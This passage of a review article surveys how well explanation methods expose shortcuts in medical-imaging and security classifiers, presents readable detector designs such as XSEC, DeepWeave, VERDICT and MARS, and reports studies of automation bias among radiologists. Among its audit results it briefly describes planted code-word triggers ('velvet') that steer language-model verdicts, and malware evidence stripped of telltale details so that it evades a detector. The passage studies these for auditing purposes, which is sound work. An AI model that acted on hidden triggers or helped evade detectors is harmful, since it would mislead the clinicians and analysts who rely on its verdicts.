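An auditor who doesn't suspect a tag may never look at a tagged film, so the researchers also compared maps of untagged ones. On the hand films, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. The low similarity alone doesn't settle whether they do, since two normal networks might also produce rather different maps. But in practice, an auditor has one network and one map, and no normal network to show how the map should look.

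The blur was even harder to detect. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even when the researchers were looking for it. A blurred background covers much of the picture and has no distinct features, and a heat map can only highlight the area.

Concept scores raised fewer false alarms. The researchers computed TCAV scores for the planted shortcuts and for six parts of the hand that radiologists inspect to judge bone age, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When the researchers tested for the tag and the stripes, the scores revealed which networks relied on them and did not flag the normal networks. The scores did not reveal reliance on the blur. Using only the anatomical concepts, the researchers could not distinguish a network that relied on a shortcut from a normal one, so an auditor who tested a thorough list of anatomy but not the tag would have found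 nothing wrong.

Rankings of training cases did respond to all three shortcuts, including the blur. When the disputed film contained the shortcut, more of the top-ranked training films also contained it if the network relied on it than if it didn't. This helps only an auditor who already has the shortcut in mind. A popular quality score for rankings could even give false reassurance. It measures how many of the top cases belong to the same class as the disputed film, and a network that relied on the tag could score very well because all the tagged training films were in one class.

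### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for use. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the classifiers might rely on shortcuts and told the others nothing about them. A control condition showed only the predictions. The median ratings were:

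| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training cases | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the ratings of shortcut models to below the middle of the scale. Only concept scores did this, and only among people who had been warned. Among people who hadn't been warned, every type of explanation lowered the median rating of shortcut models from 4 to 3. This change was statistically significant, so the explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The ranked training cases lowered the rating of normal models by the same amount, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general.

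The study is a fair test of whether someone with technical experience can spot an unfamiliar fault from an explanation. It is less informative about radiologists, who know what a chest film should look like and might find it absurd for an explanation to highlight a metal tag. Later trials gave explanations to clinicians and security analysts.

### Information that people do not see

People may miss a clue in an explanation. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human viewer with a second neural network, which uses an explanation to predict whether the network being explained relies on a shortcut. The explainer divergence score is the second network's accuracy on new networks. A score of 50% is no better than chance.

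The researchers used two collections of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional objects. They planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in one class as a shortcut. For each shortcut they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, because a judge trained on only one of each might learn to recognise those two networks. They trained the judge on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The heat maps came from Integrated Gradients and the rankings of training cases from a version of TracIn.

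| Planted shortcut | Heat maps, flat shapes | Training cases, flat shapes | Heat maps, 3D objects | Training cases, 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 89% | 100% | 68% |
| Stripe | 83% | 88% | >99% | 87% |
| Noise | 72% | 80% | 99% | 70% |

A method that extracts concepts did worse, at 57% to 74%. Most surprisingly, on the three-dimensional objects, the judge was still right at least 98% of the time when given only a heat map for a picture that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person. Learning a shortcut seems to change how a network processes unrelated pictures too.

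The result shows that explanations can contain useful information about unknown shortcuts, but it doesn't give auditors a way to find them. The judge learned from 70 networks that were known to rely on the shortcut in question, and the researchers scored each shortcut separately. The experiment does not show whether a judge trained on networks that rely on squares would recognise one that relies on a stripe, let alone one that relies on a hospital's contrast settings. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays. An auditor who already suspects the tag can edit it out of one film, which is far less work than training 200 networks.

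Cardozo and colleagues give stronger evidence against the similarity measures used in the earlier tests. They found that heat maps of pure noise still scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map. The judge was right only 51% of the time on pure noise, as it should be when the maps contain no information. The high similarities in the hand and knee tests may therefore partly reflect how the measure treats large areas of little interest. The comparison between relying and normal networks is less affected, because the same measure applies to both.

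### Scoring many concepts together

Concepts are hardest to score when several properties occur together. ICON, a method Rane and colleagues proposed in 2026, scores the concepts jointly. It divides the variation in one layer's values across the auditor's cases into a share for each concept, a share for the correct label, and an unexplained remainder. The shares add up to 100%, so an auditor can compare layers.

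Suppose that a layer's output is 1 when a film has a tag and 0 otherwise, and that tags are correlated with the patient's posture at 0.6. A probe that tests only posture detects posture, because it explains 0.6² = 36% of the variation in the output, even though the layer responds only to tags. ICON first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with the layer's values. It then divides the credit for each combination, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Here the tag explains all the variation, so posture gets no credit.

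This rule reduces false alarms, but it can miss a shortcut that the network really uses. When two such shortcuts are related, the rule attributes everything they share to the stronger one, so the weaker one may look harmless.

To test ICON against a known answer, the researchers generated small pictures of coloured shapes and chose which properties affected the label. They listed 100 candidate concepts, only 15 of which influenced the networks' internal values. By changing one property at a time in the program that drew the pictures, they could measure its true share of the variation in each layer. The error is

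error = ½ × Σ |estimated share − true share|

If the true shares are 60% for the tag, 0% for posture and 40% for everything else, and a method gives 40%, 20% and 40%, the error is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. In other words, the method has put a fifth of the importance in the wrong place. The researchers compared ICON with seven other methods on 90 trained networks:

| Part of the network | ICON's error | Lowest error of any rival |
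|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last internal layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Final output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Among ICON's rivals, partial R² did best in the last internal layer and at the final output. This standard statistic measures how much more variation a concept explains once all the others are taken into account. It slightly beat ICON at the output because the output is a single number, which ordinary regression handles well. An auditor who only wants to know which listed concepts account for the final score may therefore not need ICON. In the last internal layer, partial R² needed about 5,000 labelled cases to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250. That difference matters in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce.

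An error of 0.22 is still large. It means that over a fifth of the importance was put in the wrong place, even in an artificial setting where the researchers knew every relevant property.

In the next test, Rane and colleagues took photographs of skin lesions, added an artefact resembling a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a network on each version. The lens's share of the explained variation at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, in step with the networks' actual reliance on it. The researchers then used image sets in which lenses and melanoma occurred together increasingly often to examine the network that had never been trained on lenses. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. A linear probe's score rose with the correlation in the auditor's images, to as much as 12%, so an auditor using the probe would have reported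 a shortcut that the network had not learned.

Nobody knew the right answer for two brain-scan networks, so the researchers looked for independent evidence. One network identified binge drinkers with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex, and accuracy dropped to 53% when the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex and drinking were unrelated. The other network estimated age. A probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test that held age and other concepts constant found no dependence on employment status. It did find small dependencies on three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

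Age and the 30 listed concepts left about 22% of the variation in the age network's output unexplained. The auditor can take this remainder as a sign that the list may be incomplete, but can't tell from it what is missing. The remainder may also come from listed concepts that the network represents in a way no weighted sum can capture.

### Searching for shortcuts that are not on a list

Several newer methods require the auditor to specify less in advance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR for cases where the auditor suspects that a network uses an attribute such as the patient's sex but doesn't know which part of the image reveals it, since radiologists may not see the clue.

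OSCAR compares three networks: the one under audit, one that learned the same task from data in which men and women had the disease equally often, and one that learned to predict sex. A program makes heat maps for all three, divides the image into regions, ranks the regions by importance for each network, and combines the ranks over many films. An invented example with four regions, where rank 1 is the most important, shows the next step.

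| Region | Balanced network | Audited network | Sex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right lung | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast shadow | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Corner | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The plain correlation between the audited network and the sex network is only 0.4. The balanced network's ranks partly predict the ranks of both, so OSCAR uses a straight-line fit to subtract the predicted part and correlates the remainders. The resulting correlation is 0.87, and the breast shadow contributes 64% of it. This means the audited network differs from the balanced one in much the same way as the sex network does, mostly because it gives more importance to the breast shadow.

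Achara and colleagues tested this on chest films by making patients' sex a shortcut to the diagnosis. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 films, where 4,975 of the 5,000 patients with fluid were women and 4,975 of the 5,000 without it were men. The correlation was 0.90 or higher for one type of network and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. When the researchers added more women without fluid and men with it, the correlation fell to around zero, as it should if it measures reliance on sex.

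The same experiment confirms that finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A simple classifier recovered the patient's sex from the networks' internal values with a score of 0.92 for the biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who relied on that test would have treated the two networks alike, although the biased one did much worse on its worst-served group of patients.

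OSCAR finds regions that nobody has listed, but someone still has to name the attribute, label the films for it and train two extra networks. The images must also be roughly aligned, so that a given region shows the same part of the body in each. The results can be no better than the heat maps they are based on.

Averaging over a whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some cases. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore compute the comparison for each image and group images with similar patterns. On chest films, the parts associated with sex were mainly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, while those associated with the disease were in the lungs. When the researchers used the groups to choose the riskiest 20% of new images, these contained well over 20% of the network's errors, so an auditor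 with limited time could check them first.

The evidence that these regions cause the errors is weaker. If they do, covering them should narrow the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. Covering them narrowed the gap for chest films in some settings but widened it for tissue slides and pictures of birds. Using the same maps to adjust the networks' internal values worked better and generally narrowed the gap. This method also needs a named attribute.

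The audio method of Bolaños and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer to a search for shortcuts that no one suspected beforehand. Besides the planted shortcuts, it listed concepts that the researchers had not planted, such as "crowd noise" and "beep" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The researchers found that 21 of the 30 clips had labels for crowd sounds and 15 had labels for music, which may sound like a beep when cut short. These leads are useful but unconfirmed, because the researchers did not test whether removing the crowd or the music changed the classifier's verdicts.

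### Experts as the yardstick

Planting shortcuts requires control over the training data, which a hospital with a finished product doesn't have. It can more easily ask radiologists to outline the disease on a set of films and compare the heat maps with their outlines. One common measure is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If a radiologist outlines 100 small squares, the map highlights 150, and 50 are in both, the result is 50/200 = 0.25. Under a more lenient measure, the map passes if its brightest point falls inside the outline.

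Heat maps usually do worse on these measures than a second group of radiologists who outline the same films. Grad-CAM tends to do better than other common methods, but its coarse grid produces large blobs, and the gap with the radiologists is widest for small or irregular findings. The edge of a heat map is therefore not a reliable guide to the edge of a tumour.

The comparison measures plausibility, because the outlines show where the disease is and not what the network used. Consider a film with a lesion in the lung and a hospital tag in the corner:

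| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Detector uses the lesion | Faithful, matches the radiologist | Unfaithful, does not match |
| Detector uses the tag | Unfaithful, matches the radiologist | Faithful, does not match |

An explanation map that misses the lesion may still be accurate, because the detector may be relying on something else, such as a tag on the film. If a hospital chose the explanation method that agreed best with its radiologists, it might choose the one least likely to reveal that the detector uses the tag. Poor agreement is still worth investigating, since either the detector or the map must be wrong. Editing the tag out of the film would help to show which.

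*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing a reply. One task is to sort 300 artificial emergency notes into three levels of urgency. Each note contains planted clinical signs, such as a blood pressure of 68/40, and a third of the notes also contain an alarming but medically irrelevant detail, such as a worried family. If a note has four words that state clinical signs, the audit takes the four words with the highest attribution scores and counts how many of those state the signs. It also counts how many come from the irrelevant detail.

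Here the planted words determine the correct answer but not how the model reaches it. A model might call a case urgent because the family is worried and happen to be right. An explanation that pointed to the family would then score zero for agreement with the clinical signs, although it was faithful. To test faithfulness, Delaunay therefore also deletes the top-ranked words and measures how far the model's probability drops.

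Another part of the audit comes closer to having a known answer, because the question includes an instruction to treat a case as urgent if the note contains a code word with no medical meaning, such as "velvet". Some rules require two code words together, while others accept any one of several. The rules that accept any one word are hard to detect when the model is very confident. The model's final formula converts a sum, z, into a probability. If two code words are present and one is deleted, z may drop from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay found that calculating SHAP from z instead of the probability made it easier to recognise rules that accept either word, but harder to recognise rules that require both. An auditor has to choose between the two scales before knowing which kind of rule the model follows.

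The audit also found that the way someone asks for a verdict can change it. When Delaunay sent two questions about a text in one request, one of the seven models changed 15.2% of its answers to the multiple-choice question. An explanation is therefore relevant to a disputed verdict only if the auditor reproduces the original request, including any other questions in it. The "confidence" that the software displays is not independent evidence either, because with three possible answers it is the highest probability rescaled so that one-third becomes 0 and 1 stays 1.

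In network security, experts can also say which inputs are possible. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that look for attacks in records of network traffic. Methods such as LIME alter these records at random and may produce impossible ones, such as a record whose average packet is larger than its largest. A detector's output on such a record is weak evidence of how it handles real traffic. The researchers wrote rules for valid records and changed LIME to sample and repair its altered records according to those rules.

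El-Mahmoud and colleagues then ran both versions repeatedly on four datasets with three types of detector. In six of the twelve combinations, ordinary LIME chose the same top features every time. With the rules in place, the average overlap in those six fell to 57.5%. The perfect agreement depended on how LIME made its altered copies, so it isn't evidence that the explanation was correct. They changed the sampling and the repairs together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the drop.

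The rules also changed the results of a common test of faithfulness, which replaces the top-ranked features with average values and checks whether the output changes as the scores predict. For neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. This doesn't prove that the valid version of LIME is less faithful, because the test's results depend on the values it inserts, and inserting averages may itself create impossible records.

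El-Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the top-ranked features with lists of six to eight features they had drawn up in advance for particular attacks. The method that agreed best with the list varied by attack. As with the radiologists' outlines, poor agreement could mean that the explanation was wrong or that the detector had recognised the attack by features not on the list.

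## Detectors built so that their reasoning can be read

All the methods so far try to explain networks that nobody designed to be read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that this is the wrong approach to high-stakes decisions and that developers should start with a model whose reasoning people can follow.

### Rudin's argument

If an explanation of a chest X-ray network is a calculation that people can follow, and it gives the same output as the network on every film, the hospital could use it as the detector and discard the network without losing accuracy. An explanation that matches the network on only 90% of 1,000 films misdescribes the network on the other 100, and a film whose verdict is disputed may be one of them. Even where the outputs match, the explanation may misdescribe how the network reached them, because it may use different features.

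Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features. On many such datasets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, and at least one of them is probably readable. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

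A readable model can still be bad, but its faults are easier to see. In the malware collection that Choi used, 88% of the 32-bit Windows programs were malicious, compared with 14% of the 64-bit ones. A simple model given only the type of processor each Windows program was built for caught 85% of the malicious programs and correctly classified 89% of the harmless ones. Anyone who reads that model can see that it relies on a shortcut, which a deep network could also learn without anyone noticing.

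The argument is strongest against explanations that substitute for the whole model. But an auditor can get an exact answer about one film without reproducing the network, by painting over the hospital tag and running the network again. Critics can also object that readable models may be less accurate on raw images and code, that their readable parts may depend on features nobody can read, and that they may contain more rules than a person can follow.

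### Concepts and prototypes

Rules about individual pixels or bytes would be useless to a reader, since a single pixel or byte means nothing on its own. Designers therefore have a network compute a few features that people can understand, then use a simple final step to turn those features into a verdict.

In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first estimates a list of named concepts, such as bone spurs on a knee X-ray. A second model then computes the verdict from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and recalculate the verdict. This design was about as accurate as an ordinary network on knee X-rays and somewhat less accurate on photographs of birds. It requires training cases labelled for every concept, and it can't use a sign of disease that is missing from the list.

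The concept estimates can also carry information that their names do not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the network gives "shadow" a value of 0.8 on films with a shadow and a tag, and 0.6 on films with the same shadow but no tag. If the last step flags values above 0.7, the tag decides the verdict, but the explanation mentions only the shadow. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 would remove this leak, but the network could still report a shadow because it had detected a tag. An auditor still has to test whether each estimate depends on the feature it is named after.

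A prototype model compares parts of a case with typical examples learned in training. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues published in 2019, can show a patch of the new image next to the training patch it resembles. But the model compares the patches using the network's internal values, so the reader can't tell whether they matched because of their shape, colour or texture.

### A prototype model for security data

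Shreekumar and colleagues designed XSEC for tables of measured properties, such as the number of links in an email. It gives each prototype a mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects some of the features. A network called the encoder turns the selected features into a short list of numbers, and XSEC measures the distance d between that list and the prototype. The similarity score is

s = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

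where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.01, a perfect match scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. A final layer computes the verdict from the similarity scores alone.

To explain the verdict, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity score. Suppose the best match scores 4 and its mask selects links and images, while the second-best scores 2 and its mask selects images and address length. In the explanation, links then score 4, images 6 and address length 2. XSEC calculates the explanation in the same run as the verdict, so it is much faster than LIME or SHAP, though not faster than a plain gradient.

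If the masks contain only ones and zeros, a feature that no mask selects cannot affect the verdict. The importance scores are less certain. Even if the encoder ignored images completely, they would still get a 6 because the masks selected them. The explanation also leaves out the weaker matches and the other class's prototypes, which all contribute to the verdict. The prototypes are lists of numbers that people can't read.

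More complicated data also need more prototypes. With 100 features, XSEC used 10 prototypes for each of five malware families. With 500 features, it used 50 per family, or 250 in total, and its accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.4%. An analyst can inspect the few prototypes behind one verdict, but would struggle to predict from all 250 how XSEC will classify new files.

One of XSEC's explanations seems to have revealed a shortcut. A data packet carries a "time to live", a counter that drops at each router the packet passes through. In one collection of network traffic, most harmless connections had a minimum value of 31, and attacks usually had higher values. XSEC ranked this feature among the top three for one harmless connection and one attack. Shreekumar and colleagues present this as evidence that XSEC finds features that separate the classes, but say the pattern is specific to this dataset.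 The value depends on the network route and the computer's settings, so a detector that relies on it may fail elsewhere. XSEC had already misclassified a harmless connection with a value of 254 as an attack.

### Rules joined to a neural network

*DEEPWEAVE* (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network-intrusion detector that combines a neural network with rules. A program finds features that differ between an attack and normal traffic, turns them into conditions, and combines up to three conditions into a rule. For example, a rule for a SYN flood, an attack that opens many connections without completing them, may require an unusually high rate of connection requests and many incomplete connections. The researchers then removed rules that depended on known quirks of the datasets. They could do this because the rules were readable, and it would be harder to remove such a shortcut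 from a neural network's weights.

DeepWeave treats each condition as a probability, so a value just below the threshold still counts for something. In one example the high request rate has a probability of 0.94 and the incomplete connections 0.88. If the neural network gives the attack 0.9, and one ignores the extra weight that DeepWeave learns for each rule, the combined support is

0.9 × 0.94 × 0.88 = 0.74

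The software can be set to combine the neural network and the rules in several ways. Under the Guarded setting, an attack verdict requires support from both. Other settings let a rule decide alone, or use the rules only when the network is uncertain. For each alert, DeepWeave produces a "proof" that lists the rules and conditions that contributed.

The proof includes the network's output of 0.9 but no reason for it. This matters most for traffic that DeepWeave clears. Under Guarded, the only explanation for a missed attack may be that the network classified the traffic as harmless and no high-precision rule flagged it.

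### Removing the cited evidence

The developers of XSEC and DeepWeave compared their explanations with post-hoc ones using a deletion test. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, runs the detector again and checks how far the original verdict weakens. If the verdict depended on those features, its probability should fall sharply. Saad and colleagues report the probability that remained:

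| Explanation | 1 item removed | 3 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeave's proof | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

DeepWeave's explanations contained only 2.4 conditions on average. But the comparison with SHAP and Integrated Gradients mixes two detectors, because Saad and colleagues applied those methods to a separate neural network. DeepWeave used the Guarded setting, in which an attack verdict requires a satisfied rule. If the request rate in the SYN-flood example is removed and its probability drops to 0.02, the support falls from 0.74 to 0.016 regardless of the network's output.

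An accurate explanation can also do badly on this test when a detector spreads its evidence widely. Suppose a detector averages ten copies of one feature, all equal to 1. Removing any one copy still leaves a score of 0.9, even if the explanation correctly gives each copy a tenth of the credit. The neural network in the comparison took 79 features as input, many of them related. The figures show that DeepWeave's verdicts depend on a few readable conditions, but they don't show that SHAP's explanations of the other network were wrong.

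Saad and colleagues also trained the detectors five times. DeepWeave's leading rule stayed the same for 96.4% of cases, while the leading feature stayed the same for 24.3% with Integrated Gradients and 18.8% with SHAP. All the DeepWeave versions shared one fixed set of rules, which must explain some of this stability.

To test XSEC, Shreekumar and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with random values. XSEC did about as well as most other methods, but Occlusion, a post-hoc method that changes one feature at a time and records the effect, did best. This is unsurprising because Occlusion measures nearly the same thing as the test. A second test kept the top-ranked features and randomised the rest, which should leave the verdict unchanged if the explanation is faithful. XSEC did better on this test, ranking first on three of five datasets. Both tests also compared explanations of different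 detectors.

### What the readable designs cost in accuracy

Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network and a version of ProtoPNet adapted to security data:

| Task | XSEC | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 99.80% |
| Phishing websites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 96.30% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 99.47% |
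| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 96.56% |
| Types of network attack | 99.92% | 99.92% | 100.00% |

XSEC's developers describe the loss in performance as minimal, and on average XSEC is less than one percentage point behind the ordinary network. But on phishing websites, XSEC flagged 7.1% of legitimate sites and the ordinary network 3.8%, so analysts would have to dismiss nearly twice as many false alarms. ProtoPNet matched or beat the ordinary network on four of the five tasks, which supports Rudin's view that a prototype design need not reduce accuracy. However, its explanations did worse than XSEC's in the faithfulness tests.

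DeepWeave was often more accurate than its neural counterpart. The next table gives the macro-F1 for detecting attacks from summaries of whole connections. This score runs from 0 to 1, accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and gives every class equal weight.

| Detector | 50 labelled cases per attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWeave, Guarded | 0.849 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 0.925 |
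| Its neural network alone | 0.595 | 0.762 | 0.789 | about 0.79 |
| Its rules alone | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.603 | 0.664 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.574 | 0.778 | 0.825 | 0.936 |

DeepWeave's advantage with 50 cases comes partly from extra data, because its rules came from a larger collection of older labelled traffic. With 10,000 cases per attack, a large set of decision trees did slightly better than DeepWeave. Stronger evidence for DeepWeave is that it did better than the neural network, as a detector with sound reasons should, when Saad and colleagues moved both from office traffic to traffic from internet-connected devices. Before any further training of the networks, DeepWeave's result was 14% higher, though its rules had new thresholds suited to the new traffic.

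These results come from tables of measured features, where Rudin expected readable models to do well. They do not settle the dispute about chest films or raw program bytes. The developers also tested their own systems, which they had more reason to tune than the competing ones.

### Translating records into logic

In another design, a language model does the reading and a separate program makes the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, which decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. The language model first translates the trial's criteria into a logical formula, such as

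age ≥ 18 AND cancer stage = 4 AND kidney function ≥ 60

It then looks up each value in the patient's record and marks it as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown. A solver, a program that checks whether a formula can be true, decides whether the patient is eligible. A 65-year-old patient with stage 3 cancer and no kidney test is ineligible, because no kidney result could make the formula true. The solver also finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, in this case a change of stage. If the patient had stage 4 cancer, the solver would find the patient eligible and list adequate kidney function as an assumption.

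The solver's reasoning is certain to match the decision, but the translation may be wrong. A language model judged 94.3% of 348 translated criteria fully correct. Most errors involved nested conditions or negation. The translation also lost part of a range in at least four of 40 trials, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions. A clinician can find such an error by comparing the formula with the original text, without knowing why the translating model made it.

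Of VERDICT's 59 disagreements with the reference decisions on these 363 cases, 31 came from how it handled facts that the record did not mention. In an example from another set of cases, it accepted a man with a suspected blood clot in the lung for a trial, although the record confirmed only his age. Its explanation listed 12 items to check at the first visit, including the scan to confirm the clot. A competing language-model system treated the missing scan as a failed criterion and rejected him. VERDICT's explanation shows that its decision depends on a policy about missing facts, and a hospital can change that policy.

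On the same 363 cases, VERDICT was more accurate than the systems that used a language model alone. Its F1 scores with three models were 0.828, 0.800 and 0.738, compared with 0.776, 0.704 and 0.663 for the best of those systems. Another system with a solver scored 0.700, 0.700 and 0.470, so a solver alone does not guarantee accuracy.

The developers also tested whether the stated reasons for rejecting patients were the real ones. They had a language model edit each record so that the reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. VERDICT reversed 84.3% of its rejections, compared with 65.0% for the best system without a solver. A clinician then reviewed a sample of the edits and judged only 7 of VERDICT's 15 valid. After correction for invalid edits, the estimates were 80.9% for VERDICT (range 56% to 95%) and 72.7% for the other system, so the difference is uncertain. Within the formula,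 removing the stated reasons always reverses the rejection by design, and the failures come from editing the record or translating it again.

A clinician who compared explanations from VERDICT and one competitor preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, but it comes from a single person and does not measure faithfulness.

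### Claims scored by fixed rules

Choi's system, MARS, also separates interpretation from decision, but uses arithmetic instead of logic. A language model reads the evidence about a program and writes a list of claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Fixed rules multiply a weight for the category by a factor for the severity and add up the results. This invented file has three claims:

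| Claim | Category weight | Severity factor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious use of system functions, severity 4 | 2.2 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Suspicious web address, severity 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Signature of a known publisher, severity 3 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 2.25 |

Choi set a separate threshold for each language model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a total below 2.575 means "benign", so this file would pass. If the model had given the first claim a severity of 5, that claim would have contributed 3.30 and the total would have been 2.80, enough for "suspicious". The analyst can see how the severity affects the verdict, but not why the model gave a 4 rather than a 5. The total also doesn't show whether the claims are true or whether the model left something out, and no expert checked the claims for accuracy.

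Choi compared this method with asking the same models directly for a verdict on the same evidence:

| Language model | Accuracy, direct verdict | Accuracy, scored claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% |

The readable method did worse than direct verdicts in every comparison, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that readability worsens detection than most comparisons provide, because both methods used the same models and input evidence, and the result went against Choi's own system. The result applies to these categories and weights, and a better set of rules might narrow the gap. Adjusting the threshold alone would not close it. The readable method was also easier to evade. When Choi removed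 web addresses and other telltale details from the input evidence, the share of malware caught fell by 29.2 points with the readable method and 10.0 points with direct verdicts.

Fixed rules did not make the whole system consistent, since a model may write different claims each time it reads the same file. In ten repeated runs, models were more consistent about whether to raise an alert when they gave verdicts directly than when the rules calculated verdicts from their claims. However, storing the claims allows verdicts to be checked later. Choi recalculated 9,456 recorded verdicts from stored claims and got the same label every time, including for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. A company can also change a weight in the rules and see which past verdicts would change, without running a language model again.

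A company might combine the two methods by acting on the more accurate direct verdict and storing the claims next to it. The claims would then no longer determine the verdict, so they would be another explanation that might not match how the model reached it, which is the problem Rudin wanted to avoid.

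## Trials with clinicians and security analysts

If a network wrongly marks a chest X-ray as normal, an explanation helps the patient only if the doctor reading the explanation notices the mistake. Accepting a wrong verdict is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. To find out whether explanations reduce over-reliance, researchers have knowingly given professionals wrong verdicts, with and without an explanation.

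### How strongly a wrong verdict pulls

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
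|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The figures compare cases with wrong suggestions to cases with right ones, not to cases read without any suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures don't carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated and began with ten correct suggestions to build the readers' trust.

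AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a similar effect in a pilot study of a commercial tool. Ten readers looked at mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with the tool. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases slightly less closely. But where the tool had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

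False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated healthy scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings with or without the false alarm.

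### Heat maps for a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a model with a systematic fault. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause.

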